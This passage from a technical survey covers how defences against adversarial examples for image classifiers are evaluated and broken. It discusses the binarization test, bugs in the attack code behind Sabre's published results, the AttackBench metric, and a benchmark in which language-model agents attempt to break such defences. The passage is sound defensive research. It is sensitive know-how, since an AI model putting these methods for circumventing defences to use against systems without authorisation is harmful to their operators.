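3. Train a new last layer with two classes. The original image and the inner versions belong to one class, and the versions at the limit belong to the other. If the layer can't separate them perfectly, skip this image.
4. Run the original attack on the new network, with the same settings and the same limit.
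5. Try about as many random changes as the attack made queries, and see whether any of them succeeds.

Every version at the limit is an adversarial example for the new network, so a good attack should nearly always find one. Zimmermann and colleagues set the pass mark at 95% of images. The random trials show whether the test was too easy. Adding inner versions makes the test harder, and adding versions at the limit makes it easier. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest setting and easing it until the attack almost always succeeds. If random changes then succeed as often as the attack, the attack is probably poor.

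Zimmermann and colleagues applied the test to thirteen published defences with flawed evaluations. The original attacks failed it for eleven of them, nine of which other researchers had already broken. For one of the two that had not been broken before, the attack found the planted example only 4% of the time because a mistake in the code let some of the network's internal statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and increased the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack passed the test perfectly, and the defence's robust accuracy fell from 60.15% to 1% or less. The other defence was a detector that the original attack had ignored. An attack that took it into account reduced robust accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

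Four of the later attacks that broke the defences they targeted also missed the pass mark. Their successes still count, because a low score is a reason to doubt an attack only when it fails. One of the four was Bryniarski and colleagues' attack on trapdoors, so a still stronger attack on that defence may exist.

Two flawed evaluations passed the test. One passed because the test was too easy, with random changes succeeding more than 75% of the time. In the other, the attack worked but was given the wrong labels, so it tried to move each image away from the network's own prediction instead of the correct class. When the prediction was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected it. The test can't reveal this mistake because the new network used in the test always classifies the original image correctly.

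Lindqvist's figures suggest the same mistake. In five of the ten CIFAR-10 examples printed in 2020, the network scored the decoy above the real class before the attack, and the attack reversed the order. An attack that started from the correct label would have left these images unchanged, because they were already misclassified. The mistake could also explain why the undefended network kept about 8.5% accuracy under an attack that should have left none. That network misclassified 15.7% of the unaltered images, and pushing such an image over the nearest boundary will often move it into the correct class.

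The binarization test would need to be adapted for decoy classes. The standard version replaces the layer that produces Target Training's 20 outputs, so the decoys would disappear and an attack that does not account for the merging step could pass. Zimmermann and colleagues advise keeping the same kind of final stage as the original, which here would mean four outputs, two for the new classes and two for their decoys, followed by the merging step. An attack that stops at the first decoy would then leave the merged answer unchanged and fail the test.

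### Errors in the attack software

Sabre, a defence that filters noise out of an input before a network classifies it, shows how much one programming mistake can matter. Diallo and Patras presented it in 2024 at IEEE S&P, a major computer security conference, and reported that the best attacks on CIFAR-10 succeeded against it only 11% of the time at 8/255, compared with 29% against the previous best defence.

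*(yet another) Broken Adversarial Example Defense at IEEE S&P 2024* (Carlini, 2024) points out that two of Sabre's published results could not be right. Sabre kept more than 60% accuracy on MNIST at an L∞ limit of 0.5, which lets an attacker turn every image the same solid grey. On a set of speech recordings, it was more accurate under attack than without one. Diallo and Patras replied that Sabre also removes noise from ordinary recordings. Carlini answered that leaving the recordings unchanged would still have been a stronger attack than the ones they used.

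Some defences include steps without a usable gradient, such as rounding, and an attacker can get past them by treating each such step as if it returned its input unchanged. In Sabre's evaluation, a single line of code applied this trick to a filter that already had a good gradient, so the attack discarded information it needed. In *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses* (Carlini, 2024), removing the trick reduced accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 0% at a perturbation limit of 8/255. On MNIST, accuracy fell below 5% at a limit of 0.3, and to 0% when the attack took 100 steps instead of seven.

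Diallo and Patras then added a rounding step that the paper had not described. Its gradient pointed the wrong way almost everywhere, so attacks moved away from images the classifier would get wrong. Changing one more line of code raised the attack's success rate on MNIST to 21%, compared with 13% in an earlier study of a defence that only rounded each pixel to black or white. A third version had another rounding step, with a gradient of exactly zero, and appeared to keep 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Carlini turned that step off while searching for adversarial images, turned it back on for the final test, and again reduced accuracy to 0%.

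Part of the dispute was over the meaning of "adaptive attacks". Diallo and Patras had described Sabre as robust to adaptive attacks, meaning attacks that pick the most suitable existing method for each input. They considered attacks designed specifically for Sabre to be outside the scope of their paper.

Mistakes also occur in the public libraries on which most evaluations rely. AttackBench, a benchmark for attacks, compares implementations under the same limit on queries. Its main measure is how close an attack comes to the best result that any attack in the pool has found. Scionis and colleagues give the formula as

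optimality = (A₀ε₀ − area under the attack's curve) / (A₀ε₀ − area under the best curve)

where A₀ is the accuracy on unaltered images, ε₀ is the distance at which the best curve reaches zero, and both areas run from 0 to ε₀. Suppose a network classifies two images correctly, and the smallest changes that any attack has found for them are 0.2 and 0.6. Then ε₀ is 0.6 and the area under the best curve is the average, 0.4. An attack that finds 0.3 and 0.6 has an area of 0.45, so its optimality is 0.15/0.2, or 75%.

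Cinà, Pintor and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Evaluators*, summarise the results for 102 attacks on nine networks. σ-zero, DDN and APGD (the PGD with automatic step sizes in AutoAttack) were among the few that consistently came close to the best curve. Results also depended heavily on the library. On CIFAR-10, APGD had an optimality of 90.9% in the AdvLib library and 26% in IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox. Cinà and colleagues attribute such gaps to details such as the number of restarts and the choice of loss. Some implementations crashed, and many libraries return the last image the search reached instead of the best.

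In 2021, Lindqvist used an early version of IBM's toolbox for the L∞ attacks other than APGD. A weak implementation of an attack would normally make a defence look too strong, so it can't explain why Target Training's accuracy fell to 21.3% and 7.1% in those tests. The high accuracy figures need a further check on the attack, but these low ones don't, provided the altered images stayed within the stated limits.

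### Can AI agents do the testing?

Designing an adaptive attack takes expert time, and few researchers do it for other people's defences. Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested whether language models could do the work. They searched 612,495 preprints for defences with public code, found 211 suitable and varied papers, and managed to run the code of only 46, which gave 51 implementations. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, which use ideas from the literature but whose code is deliberately easy to analyse.

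The agent worked in four stages. It had to get the defence running as a function from images to probabilities, make that function differentiable, attack it with one gradient step, and then extend the attack to many steps. An attack counted as successful if it cut accuracy to less than half its original value.

| Model | Course exercises broken (of 24) | Real implementations broken (of 51) |
| --- | --- | --- |
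| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 18 | 9 or 6 (the paper gives both figures) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 13 | 11 |

Most of the failures came before any attack began. Claude 3.7 Sonnet got 31 of the 51 real defences running as a function and made 22 of them differentiable. One gradient step worked on 13, and many steps on 11. No model broke any of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because the models kept calling functions that this version doesn't have. Much of the code for defences from Target Training's time dates from the same period.

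The abstract of the conference version of *AutoAdvExBench* reports higher scores for a combination of agents, which broke 87% of the exercises and 37% of the real defences. Scores for 2026 models do not appear to be public, and the online table of attack logs, *Traces for Automatic Exploitation of Adversarial Example Defenses*, stops at Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Coding agents have improved greatly since then, so these results probably understate what a current agent could do. Target Training would be fairly easy to break, since its training procedure has four steps and the attacker only needs to replace the usual gap between logits with the gap between merged classes.
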